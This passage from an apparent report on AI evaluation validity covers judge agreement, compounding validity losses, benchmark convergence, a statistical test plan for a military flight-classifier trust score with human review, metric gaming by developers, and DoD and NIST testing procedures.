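Adding judges doesn't always help. In a study by Gurram that Caban describes, a panel of three language models agreed with human markers less (kappa 0.43) than one model by itself did (0.57). A program that looked for certain words in agents' answers reached 0.05, close to chance, while the two humans had a kappa of 0.84 with each other. Sometimes experts disagree too. Three psychiatrists who rated the safety of language models' answers about mental health had an alpha of −0.20, worse than chance. In such a case, Caban advises keeping the threshold and accepting that nobody has defined the construct well enough to measure it.

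A fixed scoring rule always gives the same answer the same score, but that score can be wrong. A program that marks answers about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris" will pass the answer "Paris is not the capital."

### How weak steps compound

Caban's main point is that weaknesses at different stages multiply. Let V₁ be how well the test tasks represent the real job, V₂ how closely simulated users match real ones, and V₃ how well the marking agrees with an independent standard. All three run from 0 to 1, and

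V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

A test that loses 30% of its validity through its tasks, 20% through simulated users and 25% through marking keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. If the loss through simulated users is 25% instead, it keeps at most 39%. Caban would require independent validation before scores from a test that keeps 50% or less could support an important deployment decision, and would redesign any test that keeps 30% or less.

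Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a theorem. V₁ measures the overlap between two sets of tasks, while V₂ and V₃ are coefficients of agreement, so their product isn't a proportion of any single quantity. The multiplication is exact in the simple case where the three numbers are correlations and each stage adds noise unrelated to what came before. The final score would then have a correlation of 0.42 with the ability it should measure, and would account for only about 18% of the variation in that ability between systems.

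Nobody has yet calculated the full product of V₁, V₂ and V₃ for a real benchmark. Caban tried five benchmark configurations and could not get a V₃ for any of them, mostly because they mark answers with a fixed rule, which leaves no disagreement between judges to measure. For the retail tasks in τ-bench, V₁ is 0.62, but this figure comes from the airline tasks, where agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time. V₂ comes from the retail tasks themselves and is 0.88 or 0.80, depending on the users' dialect. The formula is most useful as a warning that three fairly good stages can make a poor test. The cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.30 need more support before anyone relies on them.

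### Agreement with the right things

Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that it agrees less with measures of other constructs. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looks for both by ranking 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same capability. Some benchmarks with the same question format or marking method agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

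BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure social bias, but its rankings resembled those from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A company might therefore tell buyers that its new model is less biased when the model is mainly better at reasoning. Weak agreement between two bias benchmarks is harder to interpret, because each could measure a real but different kind of bias.

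Testers could check that the flight score tends to be lower when separately trained networks disagree, since disagreement is another sign of uncertainty. They could also check, using only real flights, that the score doesn't just reflect the length of the flight path. Baugh and colleagues used artificial abnormal flights, which should be left out of this second check.

### A plan for choosing which flights a person reviews

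Suppose an air-defence unit wants to accept the network's label for any flight that scores above a cut-off, and have a person review the rest. The unit claims that fewer than 1% of accepted labels are wrong in the traffic it normally sees. The testers set the cut-off using one set of flights and then keep it fixed. They agree on the pass rules before they look at any new data.

| Test | Pass rule |
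|---|---|
| Errors among accepted flights | No error in 299 |
| Comparison with plain confidence | The score catches at least 26 of 40 errors that only one of the two methods catches |
| Changed conditions | No error in 299 accepted flights under each condition, or an alarm that detects all of 59 changes |
| Operators | The whole process makes fewer errors than the current procedure, and reviewers keep up with the queue |

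If 1% of accepted labels were wrong, 299 independent ones would contain no error slightly less than 5% of the time, so a clean result supports the claim with 95% confidence. But it is a hard test for a good score. If the true error rate is 0.3%, the score will fail more often than it passes. Testers who can label more flights can allow a few errors instead:

| Errors allowed | Accepted flights needed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.3% |
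|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 90% |

Testers have to choose a row in advance. If they start with 299 cases, find one error and continue to 473, a score with a true error rate of 1% will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The flights also have to be independent, because ten flights that detour around the same storm are closer to one test than to ten. Whoever labels them should work from flight plans and controllers' records without seeing the network's answer, since seeing it may make them agree too readily.

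A useless score can also pass this test. If the network gets only 0.3% of all flights wrong, even a random score would keep errors among accepted flights below 1%. So the testers compare the score with the network's plain confidence, letting each method send 20% of flights to review. They then look at the errors that only one method caught. If the methods are equally good, each should catch about half of these, and if there are 40, the new score would catch 26 or more only 4% of the time. If it catches fewer than 26, the unit should use plain confidence.

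If the network gets 4% of flights wrong and the two methods differ on a fifth of those errors, finding 40 errors on which they differ might take 5,000 flights. Only the flights that one method flags and the other accepts need labels, because the rest can't affect the result. If half the flights each method flags are also flagged by the other, that leaves 1,000 to label.

The unit should test the score under changed conditions it can foresee, such as winter storms, a new data supplier, or pilots who deliberately imitate normal traffic. Where the score does not perform as claimed, the unit can still use it if an alarm detects the change and sends every flight to a person. If the alarm detects all 59 changes in a test of 59, the unit can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such changes.

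The operator test is needed because the 1% limit covers only the accepted flights. Suppose the score accepts 8,000 of 10,000 flights and 0.5% of those labels are wrong, or 40 errors. Suppose also that the network mislabeled 360 of the 2,000 flights sent to review. If the reviewers correct 80% of those errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct labels, they leave 72 errors and add about 33. The total is about 145 errors, or 1.45% of all flights, and most of them are in flights that a person checked. A better score would reduce that total only a little, while better flight plans for the reviewers might reduce it much more.

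### When developers aim at the metric

A metric usually tracks quality best before anyone has a reason to raise the score. The Department of Defense guidebook quotes Goodhart's Law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The guidebook advises policymakers to specify outcomes and processes instead of particular metrics.

The flight score would be easy to game. A developer whose contract depends on the average Trust value could penalise the network during training whenever neighbouring flights produce different heat maps. The heat maps would agree more and Trust would rise, even if the network classified flights no better than before. A team that keeps whichever changes raise the score will move towards the same result without intending to.

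Trying many versions has a similar effect. If a developer submits 20 versions that each have a true error rate of 1% and make unrelated errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the 299-flight test.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires a held-back set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. This prevents them from training on the test cases or choosing the version of the system that happens to do well on them. The protection weakens with repeated use because developers learn a little about the test from every reported result. Testers can slow this down by limiting the number of attempts, reporting only a pass or a fail, and adding new cases over time, which the manual also calls for.

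Testing on secret flights won't help if the testers only calculate the average Trust value, because a network trained to produce matching heat maps would probably produce them for new flights too. The testers also have to count wrong labels on the secret flights.

The same problem can affect whole programmes. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) requires metrics for how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and makes these the main basis for future funding. A programme office can increase use by making a tool the default, which would increase reliance on the tool whether or not that reliance was justified.

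### What official procedures ask for

The Pentagon's manual comes closest to the plan for the flight score. It requires held-back data that includes both familiar cases and out-of-distribution inputs. Testers must check whether users can predict what the system will do and can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and must be able to detect when incoming data drifts from the training data. Programme managers must write down in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service.

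However, the manual doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, which the Department of Defense intends to add when test procedures mature. The manual therefore covers a flight classifier but not a planning agent built on a language model, although the January 2026 strategy is largely about getting such models into service. As of March 2026, the Pentagon also planned to revise its policies on testing weapon systems by the end of the year, according to GAO, which had recommended shorter, repeated rounds of testing.

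NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, 18 September 2026) sets out the components of an evaluation in the style of the ARIA pilot, which produced the CoRIx scores. NIST is also developing the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for designing tests around a particular system's risks and goals, and asked for comments on it in August (UMBC, 2026). NIST argues in its *ARIA Design Document* that measuring AI risk requires new methods, metrics and data that account for what happens when people use AI in the real world.

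The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop methods for this kind of assessment. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* quotes Kim Sablon, then the official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, on the need to consider how humans and machines divide roles. As part of that work, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues studied 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

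Mezzacappa and colleagues thought existing trust questionnaires were too general for weapons, so they wrote a new one with help from experienced soldiers. It asked, for example, whether soldiers would prefer the machine or a human comrade for tasks such as covering fire. They then ran a factor analysis on answers from 67 participants at three events. One group of questions reflected whether the machine followed the mission plan, another its dangers, and a third how it compared with a soldier. A fourth made little sense, because positive questions about trust counted in the negative direction. They concluded that the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, possibly because some questions were confusing.

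That result is useful, and it came before anyone had used the questionnaire to approve a weapon. The live-fire event was also well designed for studying calibration. Three groups of soldiers used drones that performed with different levels of success, so researchers could see whether trust followed performance. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The team was still analysing the data in 2025, and so far the Center's soldier studies have improved understanding of the problem but have not produced a validated trust metric.

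### Systems that change every month

One objection to this testing is that it takes too long. A team might spend six months validating a score for a model that its developer replaces after one month. The Department of War strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the latest models to be in service within 30 days of public release, lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

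This objection has some merit, but it is a stronger argument against slow testing than against validation itself. An old model with a well-known error rate may make more mistakes than a new one nobody has measured, and an enemy won't wait for test results.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends continuous testing, with automated tests that run at every software change so that evidence builds up during development. Another approach is to decide beforehand which changes require which tests. Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system triggers a new assessment, but deciding what counts can be difficult. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients by priority. Its provider retrains it overnight for about a month during an outbreak and adds a new kind of explanation. Accuracy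 holds steady, but the explanations for different patients become so alike that doctors can't use them. A rule based only on accuracy would not trigger a new assessment.

Ferrario would treat an updated system as the same one only if its function, its list of trustworthiness requirements and its level of trustworthiness are all unchanged. Read literally, this means any improvement in trustworthiness creates a new system, so in practice the parties would need to agree on how much change to allow.

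For a classifier, much of the evidence from testing the old version can still apply to the new one. Suppose a full test showed that fewer than 1% of the old version's accepted labels were wrong. The testers then run both versions on 10,000 recent flights, and each accepts about 8,000 labels. On 7,960 flights, both accept the same label, so any errors the new version makes there are ones the old version also made. Even if the new version got the other 40 all wrong, its error rate would be below about 1.5%, and labelling those 40 flights would give a tighter limit. This works only while the traffic resembles that in the full test. The testers should also compare each update with the last version that went through the full test, because small differences can add up over a year.

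The shortcut helps little with an agent that words every answer differently, and a new model that behaves very differently from the old one needs more fresh evidence. A complete new test of the flight score each month is still manageable, because labelling about ten randomly chosen accepted flights a day gives 299 in a month, and 26 a day gives 773. Claims about much rarer errors need far more flights than a month provides, so a unit that depends on them has to update less often or give the system less to decide.
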